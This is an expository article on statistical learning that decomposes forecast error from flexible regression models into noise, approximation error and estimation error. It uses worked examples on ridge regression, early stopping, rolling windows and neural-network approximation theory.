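# Approximation error, estimation error and irreducible noise in forecasts from flexible regression models

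## The three components of forecast error

A regression forecast uses quantities known today to predict one that is not yet known. For example, it might predict next quarter's inflation from past inflation and unemployment, or tomorrow's electricity demand from the weather and the day of the week. An analyst fits a rule to past cases in which both the predictors and the outcome were recorded, then applies the rule to a new case. In a linear regression on one predictor, the rule can only be a straight line, whereas in a flexible regression model, such as a neural network or a decision tree, it can take many shapes.

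A forecast from a flexible regression model can be wrong for three reasons. Irreducible noise arises because the outcome may vary even among cases with identical predictors, so no rule could predict it correctly every time. Approximation error arises when the model cannot express the best rule. Estimation error arises when a finite set of past cases leads the fitting procedure to the wrong rule among those the model can express. The expected error of the forecast is exactly the sum of these three errors. More data reduces estimation error but not the other two, while a richer model reduces approximation error but often increases estimation error.

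### The best possible forecast

Write x for the predictors, y for the outcome and f for any forecasting rule. The risk of f is its expected squared error on a new case:

R(f) = E[(y − f(x))²]

Stock (2001), in *Forecasting Economic Time Series*, defends squared error as a starting point because it is easy to work with and because, in many applications, over- and underprediction are plausibly equally harmful and the marginal harm of an error grows in proportion to its size. He also notes exceptions, such as a treasury official who may much prefer a surprise surplus to a surprise deficit.

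Under squared error the best forecast is the conditional mean, m(x) = E[y | x], the average outcome among all cases with predictors x. The proof takes a few lines, and Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, set it out in full. Fix x and split the forecast error into two pieces:

y − f(x) = [y − m(x)] + [m(x) − f(x)]

Squaring gives the two squares plus a cross term, 2[y − m(x)][m(x) − f(x)]. With x fixed, m(x) − f(x) is a constant, and y − m(x) averages to zero by the definition of m. The cross term therefore vanishes on average, which leaves

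E[(y − f(x))² | x] = Var(y | x) + (m(x) − f(x))²

The variance does not depend on f, and the squared distance reaches its minimum of zero when f(x) = m(x). Suppose that for some x the outcome is 2 or 6 with equal probability. A forecast of 4, the mean, is never right, but its expected squared error is 4. The expected squared error is 5 for a forecast of 5 and 8 for a forecast of 6, even though the forecast of 6 is right half the time.

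Averaging over all x turns the result into a statement about risk:

R(f) = R(m) + E[(m(x) − f(x))²]

R(m) is the irreducible noise, the risk that remains for a forecaster who knows m exactly. It is irreducible only for the chosen predictors, since adding another could reduce it. A rule's risk above R(m) is its excess risk, which under squared error equals the rule's mean squared distance from m.

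The best forecast depends on the loss function. Under absolute error, it is the conditional median, as McElroy and Das (2020) note, which can lie far from the mean when outcomes are skewed.

Time-series analysts know the same division in another form. Suppose a series is a weighted sum of present and past random shocks, each with variance σ², where ψ_i is the true weight on the shock from i periods back. A forecaster at time t, looking h periods ahead, uses weights ρ_i in place of the true ones. Pollock, in *Forecasting*, derives the mean squared error of that forecast:

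σ² · (sum of ψ_i² for i from 0 to h − 1) + σ² · (sum of (ψ_i − ρ_i)² for i from h upward)

The sum of the ψ_i² comes from shocks that occur after the forecast is made, and no choice of weights can reduce it. The sum of the squared differences is excess risk, which is zero when every ρ_i equals ψ_i. A forecaster who uses the wrong weights may have chosen a model that cannot produce the right ones, or may have estimated them from too short a record. Pollock's formula does not separate these cases, and doing so requires further definitions.

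### Splitting the excess risk

Let H be the function class, the set of all forecasting rules that a model can express. For linear regression on one predictor, H contains every straight line, and for a neural network of fixed size, it contains every function that some setting of its weights can produce. Let f_H be the best-in-class function, the member of H with the lowest risk over the whole population. If several functions tie for the lowest risk, f_H can be any of them. Nobody observes f_H, because finding it would require unlimited data.

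The analyst has a training sample of n past cases and usually fits a model by choosing the member of H with the smallest average squared error on that sample. The fitted model is denoted f̂. A different sample would have produced a different f̂, so f̂ and its risk are random, whereas f_H and m are fixed.

The split follows from adding and subtracting the same terms:

R(f̂) = R(m) + [R(f_H) − R(m)] + [R(f̂) − R(f_H)]

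The difference R(f_H) − R(m) is the approximation error. It depends on the function class and the population but not on the sample, and it is zero when H contains m. The difference R(f̂) − R(f_H) is the estimation error, the price of having chosen from H with finite data. Neither can be negative: m has the lowest risk of all rules, and f_H has the lowest risk within H, to which f̂ belongs. (If the training algorithm stops short of the best fit to the sample, its shortfall adds an optimisation error.)

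The identity holds for any loss, including absolute error or the share of cases misclassified, because the intermediate terms cancel. For a loss other than squared error, the best possible forecast under that loss has to replace the conditional mean, or the approximation error could be negative.

Adding members to H lowers the approximation error or leaves it unchanged, but tends to raise the estimation error. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, compare this problem to multiple hypothesis testing, because a small dataset is not enough to distinguish reliably among many candidate rules, and the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that a poor one fits the sample well by luck.

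The definitions also assume that the past cases and the new case come from the same population, which is a real restriction in economics. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, observes that forecasting theory is reasonably well developed for a model that matches the process generating the data in an unchanging world, but that less is known when the model differs from the process and the world changes. The three-part split allows the model to differ from the process, since H need not contain m, but still assumes an unchanging world.

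### Bias and variance

A second identity instead describes how a fitting procedure performs on average over all the training samples it might have received. It uses f̄(x), the average of f̂(x) over every possible training sample of size n. This average fitted model is a theoretical object, like f_H, but a simulation can approximate it by drawing many samples and averaging the fits.

The derivation repeats the earlier device. Fix x and write

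f̂(x) − m(x) = [f̂(x) − f̄(x)] + [f̄(x) − m(x)]

Square both sides and average over training samples. The difference f̄(x) − m(x) does not vary from sample to sample, and f̂(x) − f̄(x) averages to zero by the definition of f̄, so the cross term vanishes again. Averaging over x and adding the noise in the new outcome gives

E[R(f̂)] = R(m) + E[(m(x) − f̄(x))²] + E[(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²]

Expected risk equals noise plus squared bias plus variance. Squared bias measures how far the procedure's average forecast lies from the best forecast. Variance measures how much individual fits scatter around their average. Unlike the split into approximation and estimation error, this derivation relies on squared error, which makes the cross terms cancel.

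Geman and colleagues illustrate bias and variance with two extreme procedures. The first connects the data points, so the forecast at each training input is the outcome recorded there. At those inputs it has no bias, since the recorded outcome is right on average, but its variance equals the full variance of the noise. The second ignores the data and always returns the same function, chosen in advance. Its variance is zero, but its bias grows with the distance between that function and m. Most useful methods lie between these extremes, smoothing the data enough to reduce the variance without flattening real peaks and valleys in m.

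Like the earlier split, this one begins with the noise term and then divides the remaining error into a part that seems due to the model and a part that seems due to the data. Writers often treat the two splits as one result. Brown and Ali collect examples from journal articles, doctoral theses, a popular online textbook and university lecture slides, many of which equate bias with approximation error and variance with estimation error. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, describes the paired terms as qualitatively similar but not the same. This is correct, because f̄ and f_H are different functions with different definitions.

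### Origins

The two identities come from separate literatures. Brown and Ali credit the approximation–estimation split to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, whose *Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1974) helped found statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of what fitting procedures can learn from finite data.

The statistician Ulf Grenander described the tension between bias and variance as a kind of "uncertainty principle" in the early 1950s, and Neal also finds the trade-off in a 1990 textbook by Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani. The 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues brought the decomposition to researchers working on neural networks. They argued that a network flexible enough to learn almost anything would need prohibitively large training sets for hard problems of perception, and that faster computers would not help because the shortage was of data. The topic is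 still a standard part of teaching. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer's *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a graduate textbook in preparation, has a section on bias, variance and risk in its chapter on linear regression.

The split between approximation error and estimation error matters to economic forecasters because their samples are short and their models are rarely right. In the section *Nonlinear models* of his 2001 chapter, Stock writes that using many parameters reduces approximation error but can increase estimation error, a serious problem given the fairly short histories available for macroeconomic series. The econometrician Halbert White made this theme central to his 2006 handbook chapter, *Approximate Nonlinear Forecasting Methods*. He points out that economic models are typically misspecified, so their forecasts only approximate the best possible one. Nonlinear methods can in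 principle approximate it more closely, but they require heavy computation, risk overfitting and produce results that are hard to interpret. White proposed a family of methods named QuickNet to keep the benefit while limiting these problems. Kock and Teräsvirta, who studied neural networks as economic forecasting tools, describe its main step as turning a difficult nonlinear estimation problem into one of selecting and estimating a linear model.

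### A straight line fitted to a curve

With a small enough sample, a model that cannot represent the true regression function may forecast better than one that can. Geman and colleagues make this point in general terms.

Let x be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and let the outcome be y = x² + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and variance 4 and is independent of x. The conditional mean is m(x) = x², and the irreducible noise is 4. One analyst fits a straight line, a + bx, by least squares. Another fits a quadratic, a + bx + cx². Only the class of quadratics contains m.

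**Approximation error.** The best line has slope zero, because x² is symmetric around zero and rises as much on the left as on the right. Its height is the average of x², which is 1/3. So f_H is the constant 1/3, and the approximation error is its mean squared distance from the curve:

E[(x² − 1/3)²] = E[x⁴] − 1/9 = 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45 ≈ 0.089

For the quadratic the approximation error is zero.

**Estimation error of the line.** Write the fitted line as â + b̂x. Since x has mean zero and mean square 1/3, the line's mean squared distance from the constant 1/3 is

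(â − 1/3)² + b̂²/3

The expected size of this quantity depends on the scatter of the data around the best line. That scatter, call it u, has two sources: u = ε + (x² − 1/3). To first order, meaning that terms shrinking faster than 1/n drop out, the error in â is the sample average of u, and b̂ is three times the sample average of xu. The expected contributions to the estimation error are then

- from the height: E[u²]/n = (4 + 4/45)/n
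- from the slope: 3E[x²u²]/n = (4 + 44/315)/n

Together they come to (8 + 8/35)/n, or about (8 + 0.229)/n.

**Estimation error of the quadratic.** Here noise is the only source of scatter around the best-in-class function. To first order, each of the three coefficients adds 4/n to the estimation error, for a total of 12/n.

The table gives the expected excess risk of each model. The irreducible noise of 4 comes on top of every figure.

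| Observations | Line (approximation + estimation) | Quadratic (estimation only) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.089 + 0.411 = 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 42 | 0.089 + 0.196 = 0.285 | 0.286 |
| 100 | 0.089 + 0.082 = 0.171 | 0.120 |
| 1,000 | 0.089 + 0.008 = 0.097 | 0.012 |

The line forecasts better when 4/45 + 8.229/n is less than 12/n, which holds below about 42 observations. Above that, the quadratic forecasts better, and its advantage approaches 0.089 as the sample grows, because more data does not reduce the line's approximation error. The figure of 42 is a first-order result. Including the next term, of order 1/n², moves the crossover to about 48, because in small samples estimating the third coefficient adds somewhat more than 4/n to the error.

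Ignoring x and forecasting the sample average of y does better still. This forecast has the same approximation error as the line, 4/45, because the best line is a constant, but its estimation error is only about 4.089/n. It therefore beats the fitted line at these sample sizes, and to first order it beats the quadratic with fewer than 89 observations. Adding a slope enlarges the function class without bringing it any closer to m, so it only adds estimation error. An analyst who did not already know the shape of the curve would have trouble discovering this from the data, since even a forecast that used m itself would explain only about 2% of the variance of y.

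The extra 0.229 in the line's estimation error comes from the misfit, x² − 1/3, rather than from ε. The misfit is a fixed function of x, but the training inputs are random, so one sample may contain many points near the ends of the range and another many near the middle. The fitted line therefore varies from sample to sample, just as it would in response to noise. If ε were always zero, three observations at distinct inputs would determine the quadratic exactly, but the line would still have an estimation error of roughly 0.229/n on top of its approximation error.

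Noise also contributes to the estimation error, and far more heavily, because the 8 and the 12 are both multiples of the noise variance. For a general noise variance σ², the first-order crossover is at n = 11.25σ² − 2.57. Raising σ² from 4 to 16 moves it from about 42 observations to about 177, although neither function class has changed and the line's approximation error is still 4/45. The three components add up exactly, but they are not independent, because a change in the noise or the misfit also changes the estimation error and therefore the sample size at which the richer model starts to forecast better.

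## Estimation error: the cost of finite data and the effect of regularisation

In the line-versus-quadratic example, each coefficient added roughly 4/n to the expected error, where 4 is the noise variance and n is the number of observations. More generally, least squares with p coefficients has an estimation error of about σ²p/n, where σ² is the noise variance. For flexible models, the number of coefficients is often the wrong number to use in this formula. Most methods of fitting these models also rely on regularisation, meaning any device that makes the fitted model less sensitive to the sample.

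### The cost of each coefficient

Suppose that m is a linear function of p predictors, so the approximation error is zero, and that the noise is uncorrelated between cases and has the same variance σ² in each. Write the n outcomes as a vector y = Xβ + ε, where each row of X holds the predictors for one case. The vectors Xb, for all possible b, form a p-dimensional subspace, and least squares projects y onto the closest point in it. Since Xβ already lies in the subspace, the projection leaves it unchanged, and the fitted values differ from the true means only by the projection of ε. The noise has variance σ² along each of n perpendicular directions, and the projection keeps p of them. The squared differences therefore add up to σ²p on average, or σ²p/n per case.

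This is the cost of forecasting new outcomes at the training inputs. New inputs cost more, because they may differ from the average in a direction in which the training inputs barely varied. For Gaussian (normally distributed) predictors with mean zero, a short argument gives the exact figure. Rescale the predictors so that they are uncorrelated in the population and have variance 1, which changes no forecast. The estimation error is then the sum of the variances of the p coefficients. The variance of coefficient j is σ²/S_j, where S_j is the sum of squares left in predictor j after a regression on the other p − 1 predictors. With Gaussian predictors, S_j has a chi-squared distribution with n − p + 1 degrees of freedom, and the average of 1/S_j is 1/(n − p − 1). Adding up the p coefficients gives

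σ²p/(n − p − 1)

for n greater than p + 1. The table compares the two formulas for 100 observations and a noise variance of 1.

| Coefficients | σ²p/n | σ²p/(n − p − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 10.00 |

The simple rule is adequate when p is a small fraction of n, but badly wrong otherwise. At 50 coefficients, the estimation error already equals the noise.

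Gaussian predictors give nearly the lowest possible estimation error. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proves that this error is at least σ²p/(n − p + 1) for any distribution of the predictors. His proof uses leverage, the influence of a case's outcome on its own fitted value. Average leverage depends only on p and n, but estimation error rises more than proportionally with leverage, so it is larger when leverage is spread unevenly. A few cases with extreme predictor values then largely determine the fit, as though the sample were smaller.

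### Effective degrees of freedom

The number of parameters is a good measure of how much noise least squares can fit, because the method estimates every coefficient without restriction, on predictors chosen in advance. A penalty on large coefficients shrinks them, so each one adds less to the model's capacity to fit noise. In a nonlinear model, many parameter settings can produce the same function, so the parameter count can overstate the model's flexibility. A procedure that searches among predictors can fit far more noise than least squares with the same number of coefficients on predictors chosen in advance.

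The usual replacement is the effective degrees of freedom of a fitting procedure:

df = (1/σ²) · (sum over training cases of Cov(y_i, f̂(x_i)))

Each covariance measures how closely the fitted value follows the noise in its own outcome. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) reviews the main property of df, which Bradley Efron established. For any fitting procedure, the expected error on fresh outcomes at the training inputs exceeds the expected training error by exactly 2σ²df/n.

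For least squares, df equals p. If the fitted values are weighted sums of the outcomes, with weights that depend only on the predictors, df is the sum of each outcome's weight in its own fitted value. A moving average over five neighbouring cases gives each outcome a weight of 1/5, so with 100 cases it has about 20 effective degrees of freedom. Searching among predictors can raise df above the number of fitted coefficients. Suppose an analyst tries 100 mutually uncorrelated predictors, none related to the outcome, and keeps the one that fits best. The final model has one coefficient, but with Gaussian noise its df is between 7 and 8, because the analyst has selected the predictor most correlated with the noise.

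Effective degrees of freedom describe a fitting procedure rather than a function class. Patil and colleagues point out that a linear model has different degrees of freedom under least squares and under a strong penalty, although standard measures of the richness of the class are the same for both.

The classical definition has a weakness. Any model that fits the training data exactly has n degrees of freedom, since each fitted value equals its outcome, whether the model behaves sensibly between the training inputs or swings wildly. Patil and colleagues therefore propose a version based on new inputs. They measure the gap between a model's error on new cases and its training error, then find the number of Gaussian predictors, d, at which least squares would have the same gap:

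σ² · [d/n + d/(n − d − 1)]

Suppose a network with thousands of weights is trained on 100 cases, the noise variance is 1, the training error is 0.8 and the error on new cases is 1.3. The gap of 0.5 between the two errors corresponds to a d of about 22. In practice an analyst has to estimate both the error on new cases and the noise variance, and the noise variance is often harder to estimate.

### Ridge regression

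Mourtada also shows that least squares has the best possible worst-case performance for a forecaster who knows nothing about the size of the coefficients. A forecaster who expects them to be modest can do better with ridge regression, which minimises the sum of squared training errors plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients. The analyst chooses the penalty λ.

Its effect is easiest to see with orthonormal predictors, which are uncorrelated in the sample and have a mean square of 1. The problem then separates into one small problem for each coefficient. If b̂ is the least-squares estimate of a coefficient β, ridge regression chooses the b that minimises

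n(b − b̂)² + λb²

and the solution is b = n·b̂/(n + λ). Every estimate shrinks towards zero by the same proportion. Since b̂ is right on average and has variance σ²/n, the shrunken estimate has

- squared bias (λ/(n + λ))²β²
- variance nσ²/(n + λ)²

The penalty λ = σ²/β² minimises the sum of squared bias and variance, giving an error of σ²/(n + λ). This penalty does not depend on n, and it is large when the noise is strong or the coefficient is small.

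Take a noise variance of 4, β² = 0.25 and 20 observations. The best penalty is 16.

| Penalty λ | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.139 | 0.146 |
| 16 | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| 64 | 0.145 | 0.011 | 0.156 |
| Infinite (predictor dropped) | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |

The error falls from 0.20 with the predictor at full strength to 0.11, which is also well below the error from dropping it. Each coefficient contributes n/(n + λ) effective degrees of freedom, which is 0.56 in this example at the best penalty. The penalty does not have to be exact, since any λ below 160 improves on least squares here. With 200 observations the range shrinks to penalties below about 35, and the best of them lowers the error only from 0.020 to 0.0185.

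When predictors are correlated, the same calculation applies to combinations of predictors instead of single ones. Bandeira and colleagues give the general formula, in which ridge regression multiplies the coefficient of a combination with sum of squares s² in the sample by s²/(s² + λ). Ridge regression therefore shrinks coefficients most for the combinations that vary least, which are also the ones that least squares estimates worst.

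The best penalty depends on the true coefficients, which are unknown, so the standard approach is to choose it by cross-validation. The analyst divides the data into five or ten parts, fits the model on all but one part, and measures the error on the part left out. This is repeated for every part and every candidate penalty, and the analyst keeps the penalty with the lowest average error. If the data are ordered in time, choosing the parts at random leaves the immediate neighbours of each test case in the training set, so forecasters usually test on data from after the training period.

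### Early stopping and averaging

Stopping the training early gives much the same shrinkage without a penalty. Gradient descent starts with all coefficients at zero and repeatedly moves them in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. With orthonormal predictors and a step size of 0.1, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap between a coefficient and its least-squares value b̂, so after k steps the coefficient is (1 − 0.9^k)·b̂. In the example above, eight steps bring it to 57% of b̂, almost the same shrinkage as the best ridge penalty, and the error is again 0.111. After 50 steps the error is back up to 0.198.

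When predictors are correlated, early stopping and ridge regression no longer shrink each combination of predictors by the same amount, so their fits differ. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) studied gradient descent with infinitely small steps and matched it to ridge regression by setting the training time to 1/λ. They proved that the risk of early stopping, measured by the error in the coefficients, is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression.

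Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that, if the linear model is correct, the excess risk of gradient descent with comparable regularisation is always at most a constant multiple of ridge regression's. Ridge regression, even with the best penalty, can do worse than gradient descent by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) describes a high-dimensional setting in which the best penalty comes close to full statistical efficiency and the best stopping time does not. This is compatible with the first result, because a method can stay within a constant factor of the best one without matching it. Together, the results suggest trying both methods when forecasting.

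Averaging many fits reduces variance in another way. Suppose B fitted models each have variance v at some input, and every pair of them has correlation r. The variance of their average is

rv + (1 − r)v/B

With r = 0.3 and ten models, this is 0.37v. Adding more models can lower it to 0.3v but not below, because models trained on the same data share some of their errors. An average of models from the same procedure has the same bias as a single one, whereas a ridge penalty adds bias. Averaging therefore suits procedures with low bias and high variance. A random forest, for example, averages large decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data with a random choice of predictors at each split. Averaging does little for a least-squares line, since lines fitted to resamples of the same data average out to nearly the original line.

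### Where the bias of a penalty belongs

In the three-part split, the ridge example's squared bias of 0.049 counts as estimation error. The function class H still contains every linear function, including m, so f_H equals m and the approximation error is zero. The penalty only changes which member of H the procedure selects, and the whole 0.111 is the risk of that member minus the risk of f_H.

The alternative is to treat the penalty as shrinking H. For any given sample, ridge regression gives the same answer as least squares with an upper limit on the sum of squared coefficients. If an analyst fixes that limit in advance, the functions that satisfy it form a smaller class than H. If the true coefficient is 0.5 and the limit allows no coefficient above 0.3, the smaller class has an approximation error of (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04. Both approaches are legitimate, but an analyst has to use one consistently.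 The first is more natural when the analyst fixes λ, because the limit that corresponds to a given λ changes from sample to sample.

Early stopping raises a similar question, since a model that has not finished training also has an optimisation error. In the example this error would be 0.111 − 0.200, or about −0.09, which is negative because stopping early improves the forecast. When an analyst chooses the stopping time to improve the forecast, it makes more sense to count its effect as part of the estimation error.

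### Observations that depend on each other

The σ²p/n rule assumes that each observation brings fresh noise. Data ordered in time often do not. Consider estimating the mean of a series in which observations k periods apart have correlation ρ^k. Adding up the covariances shows that the variance of the sample average is approximately

(σ²/n) · (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

so n observations are worth about n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.8, 180 observations are worth 20. In a simulation of learning from such series, *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) reports larger errors at ρ = 0.8 than under weaker dependence with the same n. The difference disappeared once the comparison used the effective sample size.

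The way sample size is measured can reverse the apparent effect of dependence on generalisation. Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, studied neural networks trained on simulated and physiological series. At the same effective sample size, stronger dependence sometimes went with a smaller gap between training error and error on new data. At the same raw length, the pattern could appear reversed because the more dependent series contained less information.

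Serial correlation in the predictors alone need not reduce a regression's effective sample size. The error in a least-squares coefficient comes from the sum of the products of predictor and noise. If the noise can't be predicted from the past, these products are uncorrelated however persistent the predictor is, and the formula σ²p/n still holds in large samples. If the predictor and the noise are independent of each other and each has a correlation of 0.8 from one period to the next, the products have a correlation of 0.64, and the coefficient's variance rises by a factor of (1 + 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or about 4.6. Noise is often persistent when a model leaves out something that changes slowly, or when forecasts look several periods ahead and their errors overlap.

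A similar general result for flexible models came later. The traditional proof cuts the series into blocks long enough for their starting points to be nearly independent and treats each block as a single observation. This is very pessimistic. For a series of about 18,000 examples with ρ = 0.8, Gahtan and Bronstein count about 230 usable blocks, whereas the formula for the mean gives an effective sample size of 2,000. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, showed that under squared error this reduction in sample size is mostly an artefact of the proof. For a wide range of function classes, once the sample passes a minimum size, the main term of the estimation error depends on the variances and covariances of the noise and not directly on how slowly dependence in the series decays. Their result does not require H to contain m. *Physics-informed learning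 under mixing* (2025) reaches a comparable conclusion for models that build in physical knowledge, where dependence also raises the minimum sample size rather than the error bound. Neither result applies to a series shorter than the minimum.

### Relationships that drift

Dependent data still become more informative as they accumulate, but if the relationship itself changes, old observations can make the forecast worse. A common remedy is a rolling window, which fits the model only to the most recent w observations. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that this amounts to assuming that the coefficients are constant within a window but can take any values across windows.

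A simple case shows how long the window should be. Let each outcome be the current mean plus noise with variance σ², and let the mean follow a random walk, moving each period by an independent random step with variance q. The forecast is the average of the last w outcomes. Noise contributes σ²/w to its error. To find the cost of drift, consider a step that occurred i periods ago. The w − i observations from before that step do not reflect it, so the average misses a fraction (w − i)/w of the step. Squaring these fractions and adding them over the window gives approximately w/3, so the total cost is about

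σ²/w + qw/3

This excess error is lowest when its two terms are equal, at w = σ√(3/q). With σ = 1 and q = 0.01, the best window is about 17 observations, however long the record, and the excess error is about 0.115. A window of 5 gives 0.217 because it averages out too little noise, and a window of 60 gives the same because too many of its observations are out of date. Averaging 300 observations gives about 1.0, as much as the noise variance.

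Weights that decline gradually work better than a window that ends abruptly. For this random walk, the best weights fall by about 10% with each period into the past, and their estimation error is roughly a seventh lower than that of the best window.

The best window length depends on how the coefficients drift. Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, assumes that they change smoothly over a history of T periods. With a window of R observations, the error in the coefficients is then of order 1/√R + R/T. Balancing the two terms makes the best window proportional to T^(2/3), so it grows more slowly than the history. This framework holds the total change over the history fixed as T grows, so the drift per period shrinks, whereas a random walk keeps moving at the same rate. Djogbenou's method chooses the window whose forecast is closest to a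 second forecast that uses a longer window but lets the coefficients follow a trend. In his simulations, it reduced forecast errors substantially.

Forecasters rarely know how fast a relationship is drifting. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies how to estimate the latest value of a changing mean without knowing this. The method splits the series into components at different time scales and discards those too small to distinguish from noise. Its error is within a logarithmic factor of the best balance between noise and drift that any window could achieve.

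The best window also depends on the number of predictors. Suppose a regression has p uncorrelated predictors with variance 1, and their coefficients follow random walks whose step variances add up to Q. The earlier calculation then gives a best window of about σ√(3p/Q). With σ = 1 and Q = 0.01, this is 17 observations for one coefficient and 35 for four. Adding predictors with stable coefficients therefore calls for a longer window, which increases the error from drift in the other coefficients.

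Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, prove a bound of this kind for general function classes, with separate terms for misspecification, finite data and drift within the training window. They also developed a procedure that selects the model class and the window together, and tested it on the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. Its out-of-sample R², the proportional reduction in squared error relative to a forecast of zero, was 0.049, 14% higher than that of the best fixed window. In the 1990 recession its R² was 0.027, while medium and long windows did worse than forecasting zero. In the 2008 crisis it only slightly outperformed the best long window, with an R² of 0.041 compared with 0.039. The evidence that joint selection helps most in turbulent periods is suggestive at best, because the sample includes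 only three recessions.

*Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) compares windows of 60 to 360 months for forecasting monthly inflation. Accuracy improved strongly as the window grew from 60 to 120 months, and windows of 120 to 240 months gave the best balance between estimation error and gradual change. But a window that suits gradual change can fail in a crisis. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) notes that the short windows used before the financial crisis included no earlier turbulence.

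## Approximation error and the choice of function class

Unlike estimation error, approximation error falls only when the analyst changes the function class, usually to a richer one, such as a network with more units or a higher-degree polynomial. How much richer the class has to be depends on the number of predictors and the shape of the conditional mean, m.

### What universal approximation guarantees

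A neural network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = c₀ + (sum of c_j · φ(a_j·x + b_j) for j from 1 to k)

Each of the k terms is a hidden unit. It forms a weighted sum of the d predictors, a_j·x + b_j, and passes the result through an S-shaped function φ that rises from 0 to 1. Training sets a_j, b_j and c_j, a total of k(d + 2) + 1 parameters.

George Cybenko proved in *Approximation by superpositions of a sigmoidal function* (1989) that networks of this kind can approximate any continuous function on the unit cube as closely as desired. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White independently reached a similar result the same year. If m is continuous and the predictors stay within a bounded region, the analyst can therefore make the approximation error as small as desired by using enough hidden units.

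The theorem gives no rate because no number of units is enough for every continuous function. If there is a single predictor and φ is a step that jumps from 0 to 1, a network with k units is constant on each of at most k + 1 intervals. If a continuous function swings between 0 and 1 with a total of k + 2 peaks and troughs, at least one interval must contain both a peak and a trough, and the network is wrong by at least 1/2 at one of them. A rate therefore requires some limit on how rough m can be.

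Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, shows how many steps are enough for a step function to approximate m when a change in the predictors changes m by at most ρ times as much. With one predictor between 0 and 1, about ρ/ε steps keep the error below ε everywhere. With d predictors, the same construction divides the unit cube into about (ρ/ε)^d cells. For ρ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 10 steps for one predictor and 10 billion cells for ten.

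Universality does not help an analyst choose between types of model, because many types have it. Kock (2009), in *Forecasting with Universal Approximators and a Learning Algorithm*, lists neural networks, polynomials with all cross-products, and sums of elliptical bumps. These classes can still behave very differently on real data. Kock and Teräsvirta (2011), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Variables using Neural Network Models and Three Automated Model Selection Techniques*, preferred neural networks to polynomials partly because a polynomial's fit often deteriorates at both ends of the series.

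### Fixed basis functions

A traditional method approximates m by a weighted sum of k basis functions chosen in advance, such as polynomials, sine waves or splines (smoothly joined polynomial pieces). Only the weights have to be estimated. If m has s derivatives of limited size, the squared approximation error is of order

k^(−2s/d)

This rate comes from dividing the range of each predictor into j equal parts, which gives j^d cells with sides of length 1/j. Within a cell, a polynomial of degree s − 1 differs from m by at most a constant times j^(−s), so the squared error is of order j^(−2s). Each cell needs the same number of coefficients, so k is proportional to j^d and the squared error is of order k^(−2s/d).

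The number of predictors divides the exponent in the rate at which approximation error falls as basis functions are added. If the regression function has two derivatives, cutting the squared approximation error by a factor of 100 takes about three times as many basis functions with one predictor and 100,000 times as many with ten.

### Barron's theorem

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, showed that neural networks can avoid this dependence on d for some targets. His condition uses the Fourier representation, which writes a function as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency vector ω. It varies only in the direction of ω, and it oscillates faster the longer ω is. If |f̂(ω)| is the wave's amplitude, then

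C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

is the total amplitude weighted by frequency. Suppose that C is finite and the predictors lie within a distance r of the origin. Some network with k hidden units then has a mean squared approximation error of at most

(2rC)²/k

whatever the distribution of the predictors within that region. Barron also proved that no k basis functions fixed in advance can achieve an error of smaller order than k^(−2/d) for every target with the same limit on C. With ten predictors, a tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times as many hidden units, whereas for fixed basis functions the corresponding factor is 100,000. Networks have the better rate from three predictors upwards.

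Waves of the same frequency can point in many directions, and the number of distinct directions grows exponentially with the input dimension d. A fixed basis has to cover nearly all of them in advance, whereas a network can align its units with the directions that matter for a particular target.

The proof rests on an averaging argument that Barron credits to the mathematician Maurey:

1. Write m(x) − m(0) as a weighted average of waves. Each wave depends on x only through the single number ω·x.
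2. Replace each wave by many small upward and downward steps. A faster wave has steeper slopes, so its steps have a greater total height, which is why C weights amplitude by frequency. After rescaling, m(x) − m(0) is the average, under some probability distribution, of single steps of height at most 2rC. A steep S-shaped unit can imitate a step as closely as desired.
3. Draw k steps at random from that distribution and average them. The average is correct in expectation at every x, and because the draws are independent, its variance is at most (2rC)²/k.
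4. If the mean squared error is at most (2rC)²/k on average over the draws, at least one draw must do that well. That draw is a network with k hidden units.

The number of predictors, d, can affect the calculation only through C. If m depends on only one weighted sum of the predictors, C does not grow with d. For the bell-shaped function exp(−|x|²/2), C is at most √d. But C grows exponentially with d for most functions of the distance from a point and for many products of one-variable functions.

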